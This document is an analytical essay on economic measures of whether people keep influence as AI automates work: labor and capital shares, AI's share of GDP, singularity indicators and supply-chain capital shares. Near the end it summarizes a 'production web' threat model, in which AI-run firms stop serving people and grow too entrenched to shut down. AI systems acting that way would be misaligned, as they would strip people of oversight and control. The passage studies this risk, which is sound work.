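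Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a more distant future in which computing keeps growing and AI can do any work if it has enough of it. A worker can then earn no more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion people come to about 10^28. Computers might eventually reach 10^54. As computing grows toward that level, labor's share of income falls almost to zero.

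Total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy they would earn at least that much outside the zone, since otherwise moving them into it would raise total output.

This guarantee is less reassuring than it sounds, because Restrepo's starting economy has no computing, while today's workers already earn more because they have machines to work with. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation returns wages to what people would earn without machines, which can be far below what they earned just before the collapse. Restrepo also notes that the guarantee can fail if the zone needs other scarce resources, because its workers would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

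### Goods that only people can provide

Full automation would not necessarily stop people from buying each other's work. Some goods are human-intrinsic, meaning that buyers value them because a person provides them, as with live music. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such goods could push the labor share toward 100%. He uses a simple formula for a person's satisfaction:

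u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-provided ones. Machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-provided goods at most 1, so nobody needs the latter to live well. But machines can multiply, while there is only one worker per person. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what buyers would give for one more unit, labor's share of spending is:

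Le^(−L) / [Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K)]

This is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. When K is 10, machine-made goods are so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, and nearly all spending goes to people who perform for one another. Whatever the exact numbers, the result follows whenever there is a limit to the satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide.

Standard growth models tend to leave this out because they treat consumer goods and machines as a single kind of output. In those models, labor keeps a high share only if it remains a bottleneck both in building machines and in satisfying consumers. If machines could build other machines, labor would no longer be a bottleneck in building them, but it might still be one in satisfying consumers.

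Trammell still expects the labor share to fall toward zero. One reason is that many other things will stay scarce too, including minerals, natural beaches and anything under patent. Rivals may also keep spending on armies, lawsuits and advertising to compete with each other, however much they already have. And some rich people may never run out of uses for capital, such as trying to live longer or giving more to charity.

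Human-provided goods also take time to enjoy. If a robot taxi is better than a human-driven one in every way except the human company, many people would choose the robot even if the human ride were free. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at an ordinary concert means giving up something better, so people might not go even if the ticket were free.

His most persuasive argument is that people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because rivals kept developing alternatives. AI could invent new goods much faster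 than people have.

Trammell also cites Hubmer (2023), which found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to make. On its own, this spending pattern should have raised the labor share as the country got richer, but the share fell because new technology kept creating more uses for capital.

This evidence comes from a period when people bought labor mainly for what it could do, so it is a weaker guide to how much they will pay for a human presence once that is all a worker has to offer. Trammell concedes that human identity might be unusually hard to replace, since people already pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better. Restrepo is more skeptical about jobs in which the human touch seems essential. He doubts that parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked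 that touch.

### Two ways to misread the share

People can be in control of an economy even when the labor share is low. In the worked example, labor receives 13% of income and capital 87%. The citizens of that economy could own the capital through pensions and a public fund, vote on how to tax it, and have the power to replace the managers who run it. They would then have lost most of the influence that comes from work but kept the rest. The labor share would be the same if a few families owned all the capital, or if the owners had handed every decision to AI systems and could no longer regain control.

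Conversely, the labor share could be high while workers have little influence. Suppose machines grow the food, generate the electricity, deliver the goods and guard the borders, all for 5% of total spending, and people spend the other 95% on each other's concerts, restaurants and sports coaching. The labor share could then be around 95%, far higher than any figure in the official series. These workers would have plenty of money, and firms would have good reason to serve them as customers. But they could not interrupt the supply of food or electricity by going on strike.

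Restrepo's model separates the two kinds of work in this example. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, logistics, security and decision-making as likely cases. Work is supplementary if growth can continue without more of it, as might be true of the arts and hospitality. In his model, machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, while people alone may still do some of the supplementary work. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI, whereas today the economy would collapse if half the population stopped working.

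The labor share cannot reflect this difference because it is based on prices, which do not measure how much damage losing something would do to an economy. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, according to figures in the Forethought essay, and arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%. But a year without oil, gas and metals would do far more damage than a year without theaters and stadiums.

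A high labor share could also go to very few people. Korinek and Suh describe a version of their model in which a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns ever more while everyone else's wage falls to the return on capital. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep the labor share high while typical wages shrank as a fraction of GDP.

In a heavily automated economy, the labor share would depend largely on how easily machines replace people and on what people like to buy. Neither is much evidence of who is in control. A labor share of 10% or 90% might therefore be about equally likely whether or not people are in control.

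### States that live on oil

The labor share would still matter if people's influence depended mainly on the economy's need for their work. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) argues that this need is historically recent. Before industrialization, land was scarce and population growth kept wages near subsistence. Labor then became the bottleneck, and its average return rose about 20-fold. Many countries became democracies during the same period, but so much else changed that it is hard to tell whether the need for workers was the reason.

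Countries that depend on oil offer a more direct test, because their governments can collect large revenues from an industry that employs few people. Developing World Politics' *the paradox of plenty and democracy* (2012) summarizes the usual theory that these governments weaken the pressure for democracy by keeping taxes low, spending generously and buying off opponents. The worry about states funded by taxes on AI profits assumes the same mechanism.

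*What have we learned about the resource curse?* (Ross, 2014) reviews a literature of hundreds of studies since 2001. It finds robust evidence that oil wealth tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

Other researchers dispute that oil is the cause. Countries with a lot of oil may differ from other countries in lasting ways that affect their politics, and a simple comparison between countries would wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem. They used data going back to 1800 to follow countries over time, with statistical models that remove each country's fixed characteristics, and found no evidence of a resource curse.

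Causation might also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and weak institutions make countries dependent on resources. If war drives out other industries, for example, oil makes up most of what is left. Brunnschweiler and Bulte found that resource abundance, as opposed to dependence, went along with faster growth and better institutions.

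In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross re-examine Haber and Menaldo's data and models. They accept that there may have been no resource curse before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. They attribute this to governments in developing countries capturing oil profits during the 1970s, most of which had previously gone to foreign-owned companies.

If they are right, rulers gained an income that did not depend on their citizens, while the need for workers probably did not change. Oil fields did not suddenly need far fewer people in the 1970s, and GDP includes profits earned in a country even if the company is foreign, so the labor share could have been just as low before the change as after it. On this reading, the source of a government's revenue would be a better warning sign than the labor share.

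Rulers' access to oil money does not determine the outcome either. In *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg (2011) names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well. Autor and Kausik observe that mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares, wide gaps in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom, but they give Norway as a counterexample. Norway invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Those profits count as capital income and lower the labor share, as they do in an oil monarchy, even though Norwegians can vote out the government that manages the money.

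Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, and the best evidence for a resource curse concerns authoritarian governments that stay in power, not established democracies that fail. That evidence gives only weak support to the idea that people in today's democracies would lose their influence if AI did most of the work. It better supports the idea that people who have already lost political influence struggle to regain it when their rulers do not rely on them for money.

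The comparison with oil states could also understate the danger from AI. An oil-funded ruler still needs soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI could do those jobs, a government might need neither its citizens' taxes nor their cooperation.

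## AI's share of national output

Official statistics do not include AI's share of GDP, and the best available estimate for the US is about 0.8% in 2025. The share depends on AI prices, which are falling so fast that AI could do far more of the economy's work without its share rising much. It might still seem a more direct measure than the labor share, because it would not change if business owners relabeled their pay as profit.

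### Why GDP has no line for AI

GDP counts only final purchases. It leaves out intermediate inputs, the goods and services that firms use up in making something else, because the price of the final product already includes them. Most of the AI services that firms buy are intermediate inputs.

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a paper for the BEA, gives an example in which a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, which the accounts record as investment in software. The AI provider's share of that is $25 ($20 in pay and $5 in profit), and the software company's share is $75. The $25 may understate what AI contributed, because if the code generator also made the programmers faster, that gain is part of the software company's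 profit, and statisticians cannot separate it from the rest.

The bureau's detailed tables have thousands of product categories, including three for powered circular saw blades, but none that contains only AI. The categories for chips, software, data services and research each mix some AI production with other things. Free use of AI is even harder to find. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites May 2025 figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and some 400 million weekly users.

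The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest edition of the international rulebook for these statistics, adds a subcategory for AI under computer software and a separate category for data, according to the IMF's *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. Countries that adopt the new edition should be able to show how much their firms invest in AI software. But these are categories of assets, so they would not cover the code generator, which the software company only rents for three months. To trace purchases like that, statistical agencies would have to ask firms which AI services they buy, and Coyle and Poquiz report that agencies do not yet do this.

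The BEA has no official estimate of AI's direct contribution to GDP. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) studies AI's effects indirectly because the accounts have no line for it. In June 2026 the bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, but they had apparently not appeared by early December.

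Statisticians usually measure this kind of share with a satellite account, a separate set of statistics that uses GDP's methods to combine activity from many industries. In the BEA's satellite accounts, the digital economy was 10.0% of GDP in 2022 and the marine economy was 1.8%. An AI account would overlap with the digital one, so adding their shares together would count some activity twice. AI's measured share would also depend on what the BEA chose to include. For example, Arora's description of AI production covers algorithms, energy and data center construction, which is a large part of current AI spending.

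Construction also explains why AI can add a lot to economic growth while its own output is small. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI investment accounted for 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The estimate measures what firms spent on buildings, power and equipment, so it would be the same if the new data centers had stood idle.

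### From electricity to spending

*Measuring the AI Economy*, by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, estimates AI's output from the electricity it uses. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek works at the University of Virginia, the Peterson Institute for International Economics, and the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in how governments measure and tax AI. Korinek and McKelvey present the results as their own, not as the views of these institutions.

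The method works because, for a given mix of chips, more computing takes more electricity. Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of how much electricity American AI data centers use. They then calculate how many hours the chips ran, using each chip type's power needs and its share of all installed chips. As a made-up example, if a data center used 1.4 million kilowatt-hours and each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, its chips would have run for a million hours in total.

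The next step is to multiply the hours by each chip type's hourly rental price. At $2 an hour, the million hours would be worth $2 million. Many AI companies own their chips and pay no rent, so the figure is imputed, like the rent official accounts assign to homeowners. The result is $37 billion of spending on AI computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing grew even faster, roughly tripling each year, so the cost of a given amount fell by about 40% over the two years.

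These figures are probably a better guide to size than to growth. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price they can find for each chip and hold it constant over time. They also estimated spending from worldwide chip sales, and they consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage. But worldwide spending grew by 291% in 2024 in the second estimate, twice the rate in the American one, and the difference in coverage may not fully explain that gap.

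A dollar of computing also buys more AI each year because the models become more efficient. To account for this, Korinek and McKelvey need a price index for AI of constant quality. They assume that half of all computing goes to inference (running finished models for users) and half to training and research. For inference, they take prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. They sort the models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and track the lowest price in each tier from month to month.

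The price per token (a fragment of a word) falls by about 97% a year, to one thirty-fifth of what it was. But answers have also been getting longer, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. The price of an answer of a given quality therefore falls by about 94% a year, to about a sixteenth (2.2/35) of what it was.

Spending, quantity and price are linked by a simple rule:

Growth factor of spending = growth factor of quantity × growth factor of price

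In 2024, spending on inference grew by a factor of about 2.45 while its price fell to a sixteenth, so the quantity of inference must have grown by a factor of about 39. Training efficiency improved more slowly, roughly threefold a year. Quality-adjusted AI production, which combines inference and training, grew by about 2,300% in 2024 and again in 2025.

### An island that trades with people

To get from production to AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centers and AI laboratories are on an island, which imports electricity and human labor and exports AI services. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it imports. In 2025, in billions of dollars:

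AI GDP = 109.6 (training) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.3 (labor) = 250.7

Training counts as output because it is investment in models that will produce services later, much as ordinary GDP counts research as investment. The figure for services is the cost of inference computing plus a 50% markup, which is meant to cover the return on the models and the software around them. New chips add nothing because they are imported, and subtracting them as imports cancels out counting them as investment.

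| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing ($ billion) | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| AI GDP ($ billion) | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |
| AI GDP as a percentage of US GDP | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.8% |
| AI GDP in 2023 prices, adjusted for quality ($ billion) | 41.9 | 1,132 | 31,213 |

The percentages are AI GDP divided by US GDP, which was a little over $30 trillion in 2025. They are approximate, partly because AI GDP includes the cost of serving free users, which the official accounts do not record as consumption. Korinek and McKelvey point out that $250 billion is similar to the revenues of American passenger airlines.

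Some of the weakest assumptions make little difference to the total. AI GDP would be about $273 billion if three quarters of computing went to inference instead of half, and about $229 billion if a quarter did. Removing the markup would have a larger effect, reducing AI GDP to about $196 billion. In all these cases, AI's share of GDP is between 0.6% and 0.9%, although an error in the electricity figures or rental prices could move it further.

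If AI GDP kept growing by 145% a year and US GDP by about 6%, AI's share of US GDP would be roughly 2% in 2026, 4% in 2027 and 10% in 2028. The 6% is close to the latest annual growth rate, before adjusting for inflation, in the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The 145% rate is much less certain because it reflects only two years of growth from a very low base.

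### Why falling prices keep the share small

The last row of the table gives the same output at 2023 prices. Measured this way, AI GDP grows by more than 2,500% a year and reaches $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the entire US economy. The ratio of the two is not a meaningful measure of AI's share of output, because nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use so much of it because it has become cheap.

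AI's measured share of GDP depends heavily on which year's prices are used. At 2025 prices, the AI output of 2023 would be worth about $0.3 billion, or roughly a thousandth of 1% of that year's GDP, instead of 0.15%. Quality-adjusted growth can show how quickly the amount of AI is increasing, but only current prices give a meaningful share of what people spend.

Even the growth rate may be a poor measure of how useful AI has become. The Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects that beyond some point, extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% rise in value. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. As an upper limit, they calculate that real US GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four in 2025 if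 all the quality improvements had fed fully into final output.

The current-price share has the opposite problem, because it can stay small while AI takes over a lot of work. Suppose a company needs 1,000 reports a year. At first, people write 900 of them for $100 each and AI writes 100 for $16 each, so the company spends $1,600 on AI. A year later, AI's price has fallen to $1 per report, and the company spends $900 on 900 AI reports. If the company and its customers spend the savings on other things, total spending in the economy is unchanged and AI's share of it has fallen by 44%, although AI now writes 90% of the reports instead of 10%.

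Semiconductors also became much more powerful over several decades, but the price of a given level of performance fell so fast that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest. AI prices are falling by 94% a year, so the quantity people use has to grow more than 16-fold each year for spending to rise. So far it has grown faster than that, which is why AI's share of GDP has increased.

AI can also reduce the value of other industries' output. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that industries that use AI more intensively tend to charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labor and materials. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a chatbot that correctly tells patients whether they need a doctor. If it prevents unnecessary appointments, measured output may fall while patients are just as well off.

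The price decline could also stop. Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI can replace workers broadly, buyers will compare its price with human wages rather than with last year's AI, and sellers may no longer need to cut prices so quickly. AI's share could then jump without any sudden change in how much work it does. A shortage could have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices for memory chips and other data center inputs have climbed. Korinek and McKelvey's method would leave out much of the effect of such increases, because it holds the rental price of each chip constant.

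Counting the use of AI directly would avoid the problem with prices, because the count would not shrink as prices fell. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index in which AI providers report how many tokens their models process, by industry and region, converted to a common unit. But answers have been getting 2.2 times longer each year, so unless the common unit corrected for length, the index could more than double in a year while AI completed the same number of tasks.

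### A producer or somebody's property

National accountants do not normally treat AI as a producer. Highfill and colleagues write, "We do not view AI itself as an asset type," and instead count the chips, software and research behind it as assets. The new international rules do count AI as an asset, but as a kind of software that a company or other institution owns. Either way, income from AI is part of capital's share, so adding AI as a third category beside labor and capital would count that income twice unless it were subtracted from capital's share.

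A country's GDP is what people and companies produce there, while its national income is what its residents receive. The two can differ widely in a country where foreigners own every business. If AI were an island economy, it would be an extreme case because it has no residents. Its GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, but all the income went to people and institutions in the human economy, including the owners of the data centers and models. Some of that income only paid for replacing worn-out chips, since AI GDP, like ordinary GDP, does not subtract depreciation.

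The choice of which part of the work counts as AI's is also somewhat arbitrary. In the code generator example, the AI provider accounts for $25 of the $100 program. On the island, the provider's employees would count as imported labor, so their $20 in pay would be subtracted, leaving an AI GDP of at most $5. One could calculate a GDP for tractors the same way, by subtracting the cost of fuel and drivers from the value of what they harvest, but the result would not show that tractors were an independent economic power.

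Korinek and McKelvey think AI may differ from earlier technologies. Better computers and free internet services still needed people to use them, so the amount of human labor and attention limited their effect on the economy, whereas AI could replace that labor. As AI becomes more capable, they argue, it will be harder to distinguish capital that a firm uses up from an agent that produces something. Coyle and Poquiz raise a related question about AI agents that serve businesses and consumers, because software spending only roughly indicates how the agents' role is changing.

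Measuring AI separately could also help governments plan taxes. Most rich countries depend heavily on taxes on wages, and a finance ministry that cannot track AI's growth may not foresee a threat to that revenue. Governments would also need to know the size of the AI sector before deciding whether to tax it. Korinek and McKelvey want work on the measurements to start now because changes to national accounts can take decades, as the change to counting research as investment did.

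These are good reasons to measure the size of the AI sector, but a satellite account could do this while still treating AI as property. Korinek and McKelvey say that their figures for spending and computing could go into such an account, and they present AI GDP as a complement to the usual accounts. The separate category would become more important if the law let AI systems own assets or keep income.

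AI's share of GDP is not a discriminating indicator of human influence, however statisticians classify AI. A high share could mean that people are asking AI to do many things for them, or that AI systems are producing things nobody wants. Falling prices could keep the share low in both cases, so a low share is not reassuring.

The island's trade might be more informative than its size. If it sold most of its output to people, their choices as customers would still influence what it produced. If it used more and more of its output to build further AI, their influence might be shrinking, though a company investing heavily to serve future customers would look the same for a while. In 2025, training made up 40% of the island's output before subtracting imports, but that figure comes from assuming that computing is split equally between training and inference, so it cannot yet show a trend. Sales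 of AI services to other firms would also need tracing, since those firms may not ultimately serve people.

Even complete data on who bought what would not show whether people were still in control, a weakness shared by other measures of AI use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis would record the same $25 for the code generator whether or not the programmers still controlled their software.

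## Production that needs no human labor

If machines could do all the work in a supply chain, including building and repairing the machines, production could keep growing without workers. Economists have searched official statistics for early signs of such an economy, mainly to learn whether AI will cause explosive growth. Most of their indicators have little to do with human influence, but a few are relevant to whether firms still need people, which is a question the argument about disempowerment depends on.

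### Nordhaus's six tests

The best-known set of tests comes from Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He defines a singularity as a point after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. For practical purposes, he dates it to when growth passes 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labor and information capital (such as computers and software), and the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is below 1, labor remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth. If σ is above 1, production shifts toward information capital, which helps to produce more of itself, so growth keeps speeding up. In one simulation, with σ at 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Capital then receives nearly all the income,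 but wages grow too, by 200% a year in year 80.

| Test | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| σ is above 1 | Ambiguous: most estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive: up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
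| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, although the share of computers had recently slipped |
| Official figures are missing large productivity gains | Negative: no broad speed-up in industries that buy information technology |

In a paper published in a journal in 2021, Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near." He had reached the same conclusion in the paper's first version in 2015.

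He also estimated how far away it was. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%. At the recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, the American share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The latest official labor share is 52.7%, which leaves 47.3% for everything else. At the same pace, that remainder would reach 80% in about 70 years, so the estimated date has hardly changed after a decade of rapid progress in AI.

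That is only mildly reassuring, because a straight-line projection cannot predict an abrupt change. In Korinek and Suh's example with fixed capital, the labor share stays high until shortly before it collapses. Nordhaus called such projections primitive. He also thought the rise in capital's share was probably overstated, and that nobody understood it well enough to link it to computers.

### The Transformation Tracker

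The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats the exercise every month. Its Transformation Tracker, described in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), follows twelve American indicators. The lab defines transformation as a technological change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it, though the lab hopes to add some of its own. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could move either way. It would rise if firms built a lot of data centers before those raised output much, but it would fall if each machine produced more and more once machines could run production.

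The lab then added several indicators. If machines replace workers, output and output per hour should both grow faster. Real interest rates should rise, partly because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Energy use should also rise, since the computing would need a great deal of electricity. The last addition is the network-adjusted capital share, which measures the share of a good's price that pays for capital anywhere in its supply chain.

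To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and allows for the fact that unusual years tend to follow one another. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019 and compares the indicator's actual average over the past year with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

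| Grade on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; both network-adjusted capital shares |

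The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings in May. The only change by July was that real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in these results. In a separate review, Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues also find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

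The two strong grades depend on an unusual baseline, in which the simulated paths stay flat around the 2010 level instead of continuing the earlier trend. Suppose an indicator stood at 35% in 2010 and was already rising by 0.3 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 39.8% in 2026. The lab would compare that with simulated values centered on 35% and could grade it as strong evidence, even though the trend had not changed since 2010.

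The lab does this deliberately, because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. The choice makes sense for judging how far the economy has moved toward automation, but it is much less useful for judging whether AI has changed anything. In its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, and the capital share began rising long before generative AI.

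Chance would also produce some of these grades. If all twelve series only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, an average of 2.4 would be graded mild or strong, and about as many contradictory. In the tracker, six are mild or strong and none are contradictory, which is probably more than luck. But three of the six concern software or computing equipment, so those three are not independent signs. An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* cautioned that its indicators were consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but did not prove that it was coming.

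Even twelve strong grades would not show that people were losing influence, because output, interest rates and electricity use could all rise sharply in an economy where AI systems carried out people's instructions. The capital share has the same weakness as the labor share, since the two add up to one in simplified accounts.

### Following a dollar through the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is more promising because it accounts for work that a firm has outsourced. Suppose a chip maker sells a dollar's worth of chips and pays 45 cents to the owners of its capital, 5 cents to its workers and 50 cents to a supplier. Its direct capital share is 90%, because capital receives 45 of the 50 cents that the firm pays directly to capital and labor. The firm therefore looks almost fully automated.

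The supplier, however, pays 40% of its revenue to capital and 60% to workers. Its 50 cents therefore divide into 20 for capital and 30 for labor. Across the whole chain, capital receives 45 + 20 = 65 cents of the dollar, so the network-adjusted share is only 65%. The general formula is:

N = k + a₁N₁ + a₂N₂ + …

N is the network-adjusted share, k is the part of each dollar that the firm pays directly to capital, a₁ is the part it spends on its first input, and N₁ is that input's network-adjusted share. Supply chains can loop back. For example, chip factories use machines that contain chips, so economists solve the equations for all industries at once.

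*A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure* (Samuels and Senel, 2026) makes this kind of calculation with American data. Farms, for example, have no research capital of their own in the accounts, but they use a lot of chemicals, and the chemical industry depends heavily on research. Growing crops therefore depends on research that the accounts for farms do not show.

In their averages for 1997 to 2023, which leave out imports, capital received about 46% of the value of consumer goods and services, 44% of exports, 39% of government purchases and 36% of investment goods, a category that includes new buildings and equipment. Workers therefore received their largest share from investment goods, which a self-reproducing economy would have to make without human labor.

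Stanford tracks two versions of the indicator. The network-adjusted share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. The second version may be hard to interpret. Samuels and Senel find that real estate and oil extraction rely heavily on capital such as land and structures, so the highest share could easily belong to an industry like these. An office building can earn rent with hardly any staff, but that doesn't show that machines can build more machines.

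### Profits, imports and old data

A company can raise its capital share by raising its prices, even if production needs as many people as before. Suppose the chip maker has no serious rivals and doubles its price, while making the same chips with the same workers and supplies. Chips that used to bring in $1 now bring in $2, of which workers at the company and its supplier still receive 35 cents. Capital gets the other $1.65, so the network-adjusted capital share rises from 65% to 82.5%.

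Samuels and Senel's data cannot separate the two causes because the accounts are built on the assumption that there is no pure profit, so everything not paid to workers counts as a return on capital. This matters a great deal in the chip industry, where Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). How much of that profit reflects market power is debatable, but the part that does is very little indication of how many people the supply chain needs.

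Capital's measured share can also change too quickly for automation to be the likely cause. In FRED's *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025), a government series in the St. Louis Fed's database, the industry's capital share fell from 21.7% in 1997 to 13.8% in 1999, and its factories are unlikely to have become that much less automated in two years.

Taxes cause a smaller problem, as customs duties do for the labor share. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, calculates that 7.0 cents of each dollar of income go to taxes on production and imports, and another 2.8 cents to corporate income taxes. A measure that assigns all non-labor income to capital counts both as capital income. The version of the data that Samuels and Senel use assigns all taxes to capital, while a newer version removes taxes on products.

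A supply chain that relies on imports can look automated because its foreign workers aren't counted. Samuels and Senel count only the value that American producers add. If the chip maker's supplier were in Taiwan, the calculation would exclude both its 30 cents of wages and its 20 cents of capital income, and capital's share would rise from 65% to 90%. In their figures, imported parts and materials make up about 13% of the value of American exports, and direct and indirect imports together account for about 18% of investment.

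Trade statistics can also err in the other direction, by leaving out a company's contribution to GDP. In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells the finished product to an American data center for $50,000. The accounts should record $50,000 of spending, $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution and $50,000 of imports, for a net addition of $30,000 to GDP. But the chip never crosses the American border on its way to the server maker, so nobody records the export and measured GDP does not change.

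The income side of the national accounts does include Nvidia's profits and wages, so whether the electronics share counts them depends on the data used to calculate it. If it doesn't, the share may look flat partly because it leaves out the industry's most profitable company.

The figures are also old by the time they appear. Samuels and Senel published in January 2026 with data that ended in 2023. FRED's *Capital Share for Manufacturing* (2025) has semiconductor figures only up to 2022. Capital accounted for 17.4% of total production costs that year, compared with 45% in the invented example. The tracker is updated monthly, but the underlying industry data is still old. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so a warning that arrived two or three years late could be nearly useless.

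Payroll records are available much sooner. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since November 2022, employment in these firms has grown by 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year. Firms may be starting to need fewer people, but other researchers attribute similar patterns to remote work or to trends that began before ChatGPT. Job counts also don't trace labor through supply chains, so they cannot replace the network-adjusted share.

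### What a share near 100% would show

Stanford treats a network-adjusted share of 100% as a full self-replication loop, in which machines produce everything needed to make more machines. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine how such an economy could go wrong in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. In their "production web" story, companies hand their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. Automated companies end up mainly supplying one another. By the time people realize that these companies are not serving their interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

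A share near 100% would be a sign that such a web was at least becoming possible. It would not prove that the supply chain could run without workers, because the share measures what workers are paid and not what would happen if they left. Trammell, a member of Stanford's tracker team, uses a formula in which machines can manage alone:

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

Here A and B are the productivity of capital and labor. If A, B and L are 1 and K is 100, output is 121 and capital receives about 91% of it. The wage is 11, compared with 2 when K is 1, yet output would still be 100 if everybody stopped working. People could therefore be well paid even though production hardly depended on their labor.

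In an economy where σ is 1 and capital also receives 91%, output is proportional to K^0.91 × L^0.09, so it would fall to zero if everybody stopped working. The two economies have the same capital share, but workers could halt production only in this one. They differ in σ, the test that Stanford dropped because it is so hard to measure.

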